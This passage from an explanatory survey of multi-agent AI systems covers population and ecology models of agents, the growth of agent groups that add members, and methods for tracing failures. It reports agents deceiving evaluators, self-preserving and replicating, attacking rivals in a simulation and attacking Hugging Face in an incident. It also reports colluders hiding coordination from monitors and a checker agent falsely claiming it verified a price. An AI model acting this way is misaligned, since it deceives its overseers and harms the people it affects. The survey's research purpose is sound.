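Suppose half of a platform's 100 agents post twice a day and half post ten times. Over a month, the number of quiet agents falls from 50 to 40 and the number of busy ones rises from 50 to 60, while every agent starts making one fewer post a day. The average falls from 6 to 5.8 posts a day, because selection raised it by 0.8 and the agents' own change lowered it by 1. This calculation separates the two effects but doesn't explain why the busy agents multiplied.

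When the trait is fitness itself and each type's fitness is fixed, selection raises average fitness by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the posting example, the two types have growth factors of 0.8 and 1.2, so average fitness rises from 1 to 1.04. The theorem doesn't apply to the pricing example because each type earns less as cheap rivals spread.

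The replicator equation also leaves out chance, which matters in small groups. At each step of the *Moran process*, one agent is chosen to be copied, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a random member. A single agent with a 10 per cent fitness advantage takes over a group of fifty about 9 per cent of the time, while an agent with no advantage does so 2 per cent of the time. One takeover is therefore only modest evidence that the winner was fitter.

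Most work that applies these models to LLMs simulates the selection. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measures what three types of agent earn against one another, then feeds the average payoffs into the replicator equation, starting from equal shares. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) builds on a procedure in which LLMs write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The strategies become Python programs that compete in a Moran process. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) instead has the models play live against classic strategies and one another, in seven tournaments with almost 32,000 decisions. One tournament puts a randomly behaving agent back into the population at every phase to stop the population from settling.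 Language models produce the behaviour in these studies, but the researchers decide that high scorers multiply. The results show which types would spread under that rule, but real owners may follow a different rule.

Selection models also cannot predict how a given agent will respond to new conditions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares an evolutionary model with experiments on language models. In the evolutionary model, members of a finite population imitate successful ones, and raising the stakes strengthens selection and helps agents that always defect. But in pooled results from five language models, behaviour classified as "always defect" became less common as the stakes rose. The two results are compatible because the evolutionary model describes which rules survive, while the experiments describe how existing agents behave. An investigator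 would need to know both to forecast a market in which stakes are rising.

### What fitness means for an AI agent

An AI agent can be successful in several ways: people may copy it, keep it running, fund it or choose it over others. These can conflict, as when users like an agent that its owner finds too expensive. Harris defines fitness as the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. They might base that decision on an objective test or on their own judgement. In Harris's model, if deceiving the evaluators adds to the fitness an agent gets from its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, but it gives investigators a reason to check whether the people choosing agents reward good results or only the appearance of them.

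Selection needs only variation between agents, some way of passing traits on, and differences in success. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that AI agents meet all three conditions and that accurate, cheap or self-preserving agents are more likely to replace others. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* leaves open whether uncooperative systems spread faster than cooperative ones. Its central estimate gives neither an advantage, with wide ranges in both directions. A population that meets the three conditions can evolve, but which traits spread depends on what people reward.

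Researchers disagree about how much control people have over this process. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, with companies, regulators and consumers all favouring obedient and helpful systems. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels object that many users, hobbyists and competitors shape the fitness of openly available models, which they think resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers with different tastes also bred crops and dogs, and that a variety of breeders makes any one type less likely to win everywhere. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can judge only the behaviour they observe and may miss rare failures.

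The label matters less for explaining a pattern than the criteria used to select agents at each stage. A company may keep the most obedient version of an agent, and a platform may then promote whichever copies hold users' attention. Both choices will affect which agents appear in the log.

### When numbers affect growth

The replicator equation tracks each type's share of the population, so it cannot show whether the whole population is growing. Ecologists have found that a population's growth rate can depend on its size. In 1932, W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Such benefits of being in a group are now called the *Allee effect*. In the *strong Allee effect*, a population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it.

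Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to populations of AI agents that try to add members. They count active systems, so a controller and its subagents are one member if they act together. During each period of length τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. If every member makes its own attempt to add others, with a probability *q* of success and an average gain of κ new members per success, then

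τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

With κ = 2 and μ = 0.2, the population grows if *q* is above μ/κ = 0.1 and shrinks if *q* is below that. The population's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because doubling N doubles both gains and losses.

Now suppose that the members collaborate on one attempt per period. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success again adds an average of κ new members for each existing one:

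τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population still needs a success probability above 0.1, but this probability can now rise with N. Crawley and Tanaka model the group's work as a search that covers more possibilities as members join, which leads to

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−γ)

Here p₀ is the probability measured in a group of size N₀, and γ is the collaboration gain, which sets how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

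N_c = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/γ)

If ten agents succeed 5 per cent of the time and γ is 0.05, the critical size is 10 × (0.95/0.90)²⁰, or about 30.

| Members | Chance of success | Average change in members per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| 20 | 8.2% | −0.7 |
| 30 | 10.1% | +0.05 |
| 100 | 15.3% | +10.7 |
| 1,000 | 24.5% | +291 |

The agents are equally capable in every row. This critical size is also unrelated to the one in the k-and-z study, which was the size at which a group with a fixed number of agents could no longer agree.

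### How much depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and do not intend it to make precise predictions. Nobody has measured its parameters in a real population, and small changes in them can greatly change the critical size. In the example, doubling the loss rate to 0.4 raises it from 30 to about 310.

The collaboration gain is just as uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to published scores on two benchmarks, neither of which tested whether a group could add members. Each fit used only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents). The fitted values ranged from 0.025 to 0.328, which would put the critical size in the example from 87 down to 12. Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a consistency check, since many other curves would pass near three points.

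A constant loss rate is plausible if agents drop out when their budgets expire, but less so if large populations are easier to notice and shut down. If the loss rate starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.0005 for each member, the critical size increases only slightly, to about 36, but the population stops growing at about 460. Limited resources can also stop growth, because κ falls when there is less left for each new member. Crawley and Tanaka assume that resources do not run short over the range they model, so their prediction of unlimited growth cannot hold indefinitely.

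The assumption that gains are proportional to population size is even more important. It makes sense if one success lets every member add others at the same time. But suppose each success in the example added 20 members whatever the size of the group. Ten agents would gain as much as before, but larger groups would lose members faster than they gained them, and the population would not start to grow at any size.

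Collaboration may also stop helping as the group grows. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 260 set-ups with the same tasks, tools and computing budgets. A single agent's performance was the most robust predictor of whether coordination would help or hurt. Crawley and Tanaka examine this possibility with another set of illustrative numbers. If the group's useful work rises in proportion to its size, the critical size is 463. If that work levels off in large groups, the critical size rises to about 550, or disappears if the collaboration gain is too low. If crowding makes large groups less effective, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 members.

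The equation also describes averages, which can be misleading when growth comes in rare jumps. In the first example, a group of 15 is well below the critical size of 30 but is not safe, because it has a 7 per cent chance of jumping to about 42 in the next period. A group of 100 gains about 11 members on average, but in 85 per cent of periods the attempt fails and the group loses 20. The rare successes raise the average, while a typical run at this size shrinks by about 3 per cent a period. If all members share one attempt per period, as the model assumes, typical runs start to grow only at about 180 members.

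### Ecological patterns as evidence

Researchers described computer programs as an ecology well before language models. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) studied stock prices recorded to the millisecond. They looked for events such as a price falling at least ten times in a row, by 0.8 per cent or more in total, within a second and a half. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) reports that they found 18,520 extreme events between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day across the stocks they studied. People cannot react at that speed, so Johnson and colleagues inferred an abrupt shift to a phase in which only machines interact. They considered the data consistent with crowds of competing, predatory algorithms. But price records do not identify the programs behind the trades, so they cannot show whether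 the number or mix of programs changed.

Simulations provide the missing record of births and deaths. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put LLM agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures foraging for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150. Each food source provided 50 units, and agents died when they ran out of energy. With plenty of food, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps and few agents died. This growth made the model calls so expensive that they ran the experiment only with GPT-4o-mini. Simulations with simpler agents can be much larger. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let populations evolve through reproduction, mutation and selection, with no set reward,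 to study how population size affects behaviour.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the reproduction as spontaneous because nobody told the agents to reproduce. But the prompt described reproduction as possible, listed it among the available actions, and included a warning that the agents would die without energy. Growth also depends on how the prompt presents the world. In tests with single agents, all the models gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave the coordinates of food as when it showed a map made of text characters.

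The prompt's framing may matter too. In another experiment, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and no food was available. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when an added sentence described the situation as a game. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, but a model that writes whatever suits the scene would show the same drop. The reported averages imply only six trials of each kind, with five attacks without the added sentence and one with it. If the framing had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

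The most explicitly ecological result is a match with *Taylor's law*. Xu (2015), in *Taylor's power law*, describes it as one of the best-known empirical patterns in ecology: the variance of a species' population density is proportional to a power of its mean. Masumori and Ikegami recorded how much energy each agent had whenever it reproduced, and found

variance = 1.06 × mean^1.80

so doubling the mean multiplies the variance by about 3.5. They see this as a sign that the agents developed diverse strategies like those of living populations. However, the formula compares agents' energy levels, whereas Taylor's law in ecology compares population densities.

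An exponent near 2 also has simpler explanations. If every agent's energy at reproduction varies by the same percentage around its own average, the exponent is exactly 2. The simulation's rules may also contribute, because no agent can reproduce with less than 150 units of energy. An agent whose average is close to 150 must therefore vary little, while one with a higher average has room to vary more. Researchers could test this by replacing the LLMs with agents that reproduce at random moments once they have enough energy. If the exponent stayed near 1.80, researchers could not use it to infer anything about the models' strategies.

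Even in ecology, Taylor's law does not identify a particular mechanism. Xu notes that researchers have confirmed it for thousands of species and for quantities unrelated to biology. *A process-independent explanation for the general form of Taylor's Law* (2014) suggests this is because most of the possible ways of dividing a total among a number of groups produce such a relationship.

Population cycles are similarly weak evidence. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, the classic model of predators and prey, an increase in prey feeds more predators, which then reduce the prey. Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026), in *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, adjusted twelve settings of a simulated world, such as the energy needed to give birth, to make its sheep and wolves follow these cycles. The fit was better when evolved neural networks controlled the animals'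 movements, but tuning also improved it when the networks were random and there was grass everywhere to keep the sheep alive. A population can therefore move towards the expected cycles even if its members do not behave intelligently.

Changing the ecological factor itself would provide stronger evidence. To look for an Allee effect, researchers could start the foraging simulation with different numbers of agents, keep the space and food per agent the same, and compare growth per agent. If collaboration helps, larger groups should grow faster per agent. The exponential growth that Masumori and Ikegami observed is not evidence of an Allee effect, because agents that ignored one another would also multiply at a constant rate. Masumori and Ikegami had also switched off food sharing for that experiment.

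## Finding which agent, message or rule was responsible

Models of magnets, markets and populations can explain what kind of process produces a pattern in group behaviour. But when a particular group of agents loses money or fails to identify a sick patient, its operators need to know which agent, message or rule to change.

### Why removing one agent can mislead

Removing one agent and running the group again can miss a responsible agent if another agent causes the same failure. Suppose agents A and B both send the same wrong figure to a program that writes a report, and one copy is enough to make the report wrong. Agent C only checks the spelling. The report is still wrong after removing any one of the three, so the test can't distinguish A and B from C.

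The test also fails in the opposite case. If the report goes wrong only when both figures arrive, removing either agent prevents the failure. Each agent then appears fully responsible, and their shares of the blame add up to 200 per cent.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems by considering every possible group of agents:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

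The sum runs over every group S that does not contain agent *i*. |S| is the size of S, and *n* is the total number of agents. v(S) is 1 if the failure happens when only the members of S take part, and 0 otherwise. With these weights, φᵢ is the average change in v when agent *i* joins, if the agents join one at a time in a random order.

A, B and C can join in six orders. The report goes wrong as soon as A or B joins, so whichever of them joins first makes the difference. A joins before B in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2, and so is B's. C never makes a difference, so its value is zero. The formula gives the same value for A. A changes the outcome when it joins nobody (weight 1/3) or only C (weight 1/6), and these weights add up to 1/2.

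However, an operator cannot work out from the shares alone how to prevent the failure. A and B get one half each whether either can spoil the report alone or it takes both of them. The operator has to correct both agents in the first case but only one in the second. To tell the cases apart, investigators need the results for the separate groups as well as the averages.

Those results take a lot of computation because *n* agents form 2ⁿ groups. Ten agents form 1,024 and fifty form about 10¹⁵. For this reason, *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) recommends looking for methods that need less computation, but the one it suggests traces relevance back through the agents' neural networks, which an outsider cannot do. An outsider can instead sample random orders of the agents. If an agent's contribution is always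 0 or 1, 400 orders give its share with a standard error of at most 0.025. With fifty agents, that still takes up to 20,000 runs, and more if runs are repeated to average out the agents' randomness.

Each agent's share of responsibility also depends on how an absent agent is treated. Suppose a committee of three approves a bad loan because A and B vote for it and C votes against. If an absent member counts as a vote against, the loan passes only when A and B are both present, so they get one half each and C gets zero. If an absent member simply doesn't vote, and a tie means rejection, A and B get two-thirds each and C gets −1/3, because C's vote can now block a loan that A or B alone would approve. Both answers are valid, but they compare the real committee with different hypothetical ones, so an investigator has to say which comparison matters.

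The same formula can divide responsibility among single actions or messages, and researchers have used it this way to explain extreme events in simulated societies of LLM agents. But the computation required grows quickly with the number of actions, and ten agents that each act once in each of twenty rounds already produce 200.

### Reading blame from a log

Many investigators have only the log of one failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can identify the agent and action responsible from such a log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, the model has to name the *decisive error*, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

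Three experts chose the decisive errors by reading the logs, without running the experiment that the definition describes. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

With GPT-4o as the reader, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. The best method for identifying the exact step was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11.6 per cent for random guessing. The models were better at spotting general tendencies. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failures in Magentic-One, a hand-built system with several specialised agents.

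Other researchers classify failures by type instead of tracing each one to its source. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the MAST taxonomy of 2025 sorts failures from more than 1,600 logs into 14 types, and problems with coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. Operators can use such a taxonomy to decide what to look for, but finding a known type of error in a log does not prove that the error caused the failure.

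Log reading had improved a great deal by August 2026. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two programs. The first turns each log into a map that links later work to the earlier work it reused. The second starts from a suspect point on the map and moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there. With Claude Opus 5, this method named the right step in 55.2 per cent of failures from the automatically generated systems in Who&When, and the right agent in 71.2 per cent. On Magentic-One's longer logs, it named the right step in only 29.3 per cent of failures.

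Most of the progress seems to have come from better models. Opus 5 found the right step 46.4 per cent of the time when given the plain log of an automatically generated system, compared with 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o in the original study. The map's advantage over the best earlier method was 3.6 percentage points, or about four more logs out of 125.

High scores can also come from the way people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents doing simulated customer service. On three sets of failures, a rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. They then looked for decisive steps mechanically, checking after each one whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that put the goal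 out of reach. In the others, the agent had given up, and the label marked that point by convention.

When Naagarajan and Streif scored only the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Between none and 87 per cent of failures had such a step, depending on the agent and the task. A blame-finding tool's accuracy therefore means little unless it beats simple rules based on position. The map method does so on the automatically generated systems, where always blaming the first step is right only about 16 per cent of the time.

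A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on people to guess the cause of a failure. Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, collecting 12,326 failures this way (*ReCast*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already identify nearly all of those errors, so the hard cases are now the runs with several agents. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in the dataset still have more than one acceptable answer. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than those agents make themselves.

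### Replaying the run with one message changed

An investigator who can restart the system can test the changes that the experts only imagined. The investigator goes back to a saved point, changes one message, lets the agents continue and checks whether the failure still happens. Forcing a firm to cut its price in a copy of a market is the same kind of test.

*DoVer* (2025) describes a system that automatically tests explanations for failures in groups of LLM agents. It proposes an explanation, makes a change that should fix the failure if the explanation is right, and checks whether it does. The title of a later paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), states the principle behind such tools.

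Replaying a run with a change gives stronger evidence than having a model read the log, because the model can only judge which message looks harmful. Agents may ignore an obvious error or repair the damage later, and a message that looks harmless may send them in the wrong direction. In a replay, as in the copied market, a consistent difference must come from the change.

The difference has to be consistent because agents may behave differently even when nothing changes. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, give a clear example. Groups of personal assistants, each working for a different person, had to place a shared food order or booking that respected one person's special request. The researchers took cases in which the group had failed and ran them again from the start, with and without changes:

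| Change | Opus 5 groups that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 groups that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody may place the order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The leader made no clear difference to the Opus 5 failures, whereas making agents read their messages did. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, the leader would seem to have fixed almost half of those failures. An investigator therefore has to replay both the changed and unchanged versions many times. If a group fails about half the time, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is 16 percentage points with 20 replays of each version, and 5 points with 200.

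Replaying a run with one message changed can miss a cause, just as removing one agent can. If either of two messages would have caused the failure on its own, the failure still happens when only one is changed, so the investigator also has to change both together. The choice of replacement matters too, because deleting a false message tests something different from correcting it.

DoVer also needs a system that can save its state and restart, and adding that feature to existing software took considerable work. Its tests covered only web research and mathematics problems, and it relied partly on a language model to judge whether a run had made progress. Investigators who have a simulator of the agents' world can explore many what-if questions more easily. In a system called AXIS, a language model queries the simulator and turns the results into an explanation, which can be only as reliable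 as the simulator.

### When the cause lies in the division of work

Sometimes every agent does its own job properly and the group still fails. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI programmer with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not talk to one another.

In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at 4,000 dollars each and discharging everyone else at 500 dollars would cost an average of 1,445 dollars per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.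 A program that treated everybody would get a perfect score, so the score reflects which goal the agents favoured more than how skilled they were.

Across five Claude models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss sick patients, or tried to fix that. Teams generally did these things less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents who could have done them.

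The researchers then compared single agents and teams with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing. The gap shrank from 24.1 to 3.9 points, so differences in these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of it. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. There, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of a 12.4-point gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

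The 84 per cent figure is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it isn't a measured causal effect. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random, but the agents decided whether to test. More careful agents may have tested more and also written better programs for other reasons. The model reading the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced what it recorded, although it had to quote evidence for every entry.

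The researchers also changed the teams directly. These are the average gains in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One programmer becomes safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
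| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change anybody's code. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The document and the lead worked best together, probably because they do different things. On the sepsis task, the lead's benefit came mostly with more testing and fixing, whereas the document hardly changed those behaviours and seems to have made the programmers more cautious. On the recommender, the combination closed only about two-thirds of the gap. A similar combination also worked best when teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

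### One agent for everyone or one agent each

The programmers in those teams at least had a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people and have to share something. They compared a coordinator, which is one agent serving everybody, with a team in which each person has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages. The results for Claude Opus 5 were typical:

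| What people share | Coordinator | One agent each | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A leader told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 70% | A rule against offering alternatives to a same-day visit |
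| Food order or booking | Honoured the special request about twice as often as teams | | Making agents read their messages before ordering |

The same kind of team failed for different reasons on different tasks. In the computing budget task, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking instead. In the shared orders task, an agent almost always received the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not read the message when it placed the order.

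Unlike a team, a coordinator is a single agent and knows everything that every user has said. The clinic experiment partly separates these two differences. In half of the scenarios, each patient's information arrived in one call, and in the other half it was spread over several. For GPT-5.6-sol, the team was 4 points behind the coordinator when the information arrived in one call and 36 points behind when it was spread out, so scattered information was the main cause of that model's trouble. For Opus 5, the gap was 12 points in one case and 14 in the other, so something else was responsible. Its agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

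A rule against such alternatives, along with instructions to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time without those instructions, so the results show that the team could do the job but not that a team is better than one agent with equally good instructions.

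### Does structure matter more than the model?

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the much broader claim that whether a group of agents is safe depends on its interaction topology, not on its models' size or alignment. Interaction topology here means who sees whose output, in what order, and how the group combines its members' views.

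Their evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents with fixed roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, considered each application in turn, and the last one decided. All four ran on the same model. The researchers changed only the order in which they spoke:

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
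| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives narrower ranges for the Llama models. In both sets of figures, the order of speaking can greatly change who gets a loan, and tests of single agents would not reveal this. Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents judge applications separately and gave their views to a fifth agent, which decided. With the small Llama model, this group approved 98 per cent of applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. It treated ethnic and other groups almost equally, but only because it approved nearly everyone.

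The experiment shows that structure matters, but not that it matters more than the model. The gap between the lowest and highest approval rates was 59 points for the small Llama model and 22 for the large one, so size made a big difference. With the large Llama model, the group with a separate judge approved 75 per cent of applicants with low credit scores and 90 per cent of those with high ones, so the structure that failed with the small model still distinguished between applicants. The experiment didn't vary the models' alignment, so it can't support a claim about how much alignment matters.

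It is also unclear which part of the order matters. The last agent makes the decision, so moving a role to the end both gives it more power and changes what the others hear. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the last role fixed and rearranging the other three.

Bajaj and colleagues also report that agents running on large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and they take this as a sign that later agents blindly follow the first. But the agents may instead share a preference, as agents did on De Nobili's grid, and large models differ in how readily they follow a majority.

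The results from Srinivasan and colleagues are a stronger test because they put five models into the same structure. This is how far the nine-agent team's safety score fell below the single agent's:

| Model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |

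The team structure severely hurt Mythos Preview's performance on the sepsis task but barely hurt Sonnet 4.6's. On the recommender task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. The effect of messaging in the clinic experiment also varied by model. Letting agents message one another lowered the success of Opus 5 teams by 11.5 points but slightly raised that of GPT-5.6-terra teams.

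Srinivasan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in safety scores each factor explained. On the sepsis task, the choice of model explained 5 per cent and the way the agents were organised explained another 16 per cent. On the recommender, the model explained 24 per cent and the organisation only 6 per cent. All five models came from one company, so the choice of model might explain more across a wider range. But these results already show that organisation doesn't always matter more than the model. To find out which one caused a failure, an investigator has to change both, separately and together, on the task where it happened.

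## Reading the record and questioning the agents

Before replaying a failure with one message changed, an investigator has to decide which message to change, usually by reading the record of what the agents did. If the agents use language, the investigator can also ask them to explain their actions, but both the record and their explanations can be misleading.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain why AI models behave as they do, usually asks which parts of the input or which features inside the model produced an output. With a group of agents, investigators also need to know which messages, memories and tools produced that input. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe how a misreading at one step can limit the reasoning two steps later, lead to a poor choice of tool two steps after that, and make the task fail three steps later. An explanation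 of the last step can be correct but leave out the misreading that led to the failure.

Zhu and colleagues point out that explaining each part of a system separately does not show where a failure began, because the explanations have no common unit and cannot be added up. One method highlights the pixels that influenced an image model's output, another highlights the words that influenced a language model's output, and a tool log lists actions.

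### What the record has to contain

A useful record shows what each agent saw, when it saw it, and what it did with the information. Many logs contain only what agents wrote and did, not what they read. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning, intermediate states or exchanges between agents.

An agent's memory needs its own history, because the agent may act on something it stored weeks earlier. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording each memory's source, when agents wrote, changed and retrieved it, and what they used it for. The record should also show whether anything contradicts or invalidates the memory. When a claim passes between agents, the record should show which agent introduced it, which message carried it, and which agents checked it and which merely reused it.

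### Six channels of evidence

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about AI agents into six channels. It adapts four from an earlier framework for single models and adds two, the agentic and the stigmergic. Stigmergy is a term from biology for coordination through traces left in the environment, such as the scent trails of ants.

| Channel | What the investigator does | Are weights needed? |
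|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Records how agents act across many situations | No |
| Attributional | Finds what an output depends on | No for parts of the input, yes for parts of the model |
| Concept-based | Looks inside the model for patterns that match ideas, such as refusal | Yes |
| Mechanistic | Traces the steps of a computation inside the model | Yes |
| Agentic | Reads agents' reasoning or asks them to explain themselves | No |
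| Stigmergic | Examines the files, tools and other traces that agents leave behind | No |

A "yes" in the table means the investigator needs the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In practice, getting them requires having the weights or help from someone who has them.

An invented example shows what the outside channels can reveal. Four agents handle a company's order for 200 units, with a budget of 10,000 dollars:

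| Time | Agent | What it read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Scout | Supplier's page: 48 dollars a unit | Wrote "84 dollars a unit" in a shared file |
| 9:10 | Planner | Shared file | Added "total cost 16,800 dollars" |
| 9:15 | Checker | Shared file | Added "price confirmed" |
| 9:20 | Buyer | Shared file | Cancelled the order as too expensive |

The order would really have cost 9,600 dollars. The traces in the file show that Scout introduced the wrong price and that the later entries depend on it. The column listing what each agent read shows that only Scout opened the supplier's page, but someone who saw only the finished file might think three agents supported the price.

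One careless confirmation is weak evidence of how Checker usually behaves. The investigator could give it a hundred files with wrong prices and count how often it opens the source. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) offers a shared set of labels for this kind of analysis, and one pattern it revealed was agents submitting work without verifying it.

The investigator can change Buyer's input to find out what its decision depended on. If Buyer places the order when the file gives the right price and total, the wrong figures caused the cancellation. If Buyer still cancels when the investigator leaves the wrong figures in place but removes "price confirmed", the confirmation made no difference to its decision.

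Suppose the investigator then asks Checker what it did, and Checker answers that it compared the price with the supplier's page. The log shows it never opened the page. This doesn't explain why Scout turned 48 into 84, but the company can already require Checker to open the source before confirming a price.

### Are groups that use language easy to interpret?

Najarro and colleagues argue that groups of LLM agents are unusual because they are both complex and interpretable. A cell in the Game of Life is easy to understand because it follows one short rule. An LLM agent is far more complicated, but it communicates in ordinary language, and people can question it. They add that what agents say can be deceptive or incomplete, so investigators should combine several channels of evidence.

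Readable messages make it easier to form hypotheses, but there may be too many to read. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, but the volume made it hard to reconstruct events.

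The important message may also be missing from the record. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push through the worse of two options. Most of these members could talk in a private channel. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The researchers' best monitor based on members' public positions caught only 5 per cent of attempts with false alarms limited to 1 per cent.

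Agents may also stop using ordinary language. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents first learned human language and then trained together on a task that rewarded only success. Their messages drifted away from human usage while remaining useful to the other agents. The claim that language makes groups interpretable is therefore strongest for small groups of agents that nobody has trained to work together, and even with these groups the investigator has to check what the agents say.

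### How far agents' statements match their conduct

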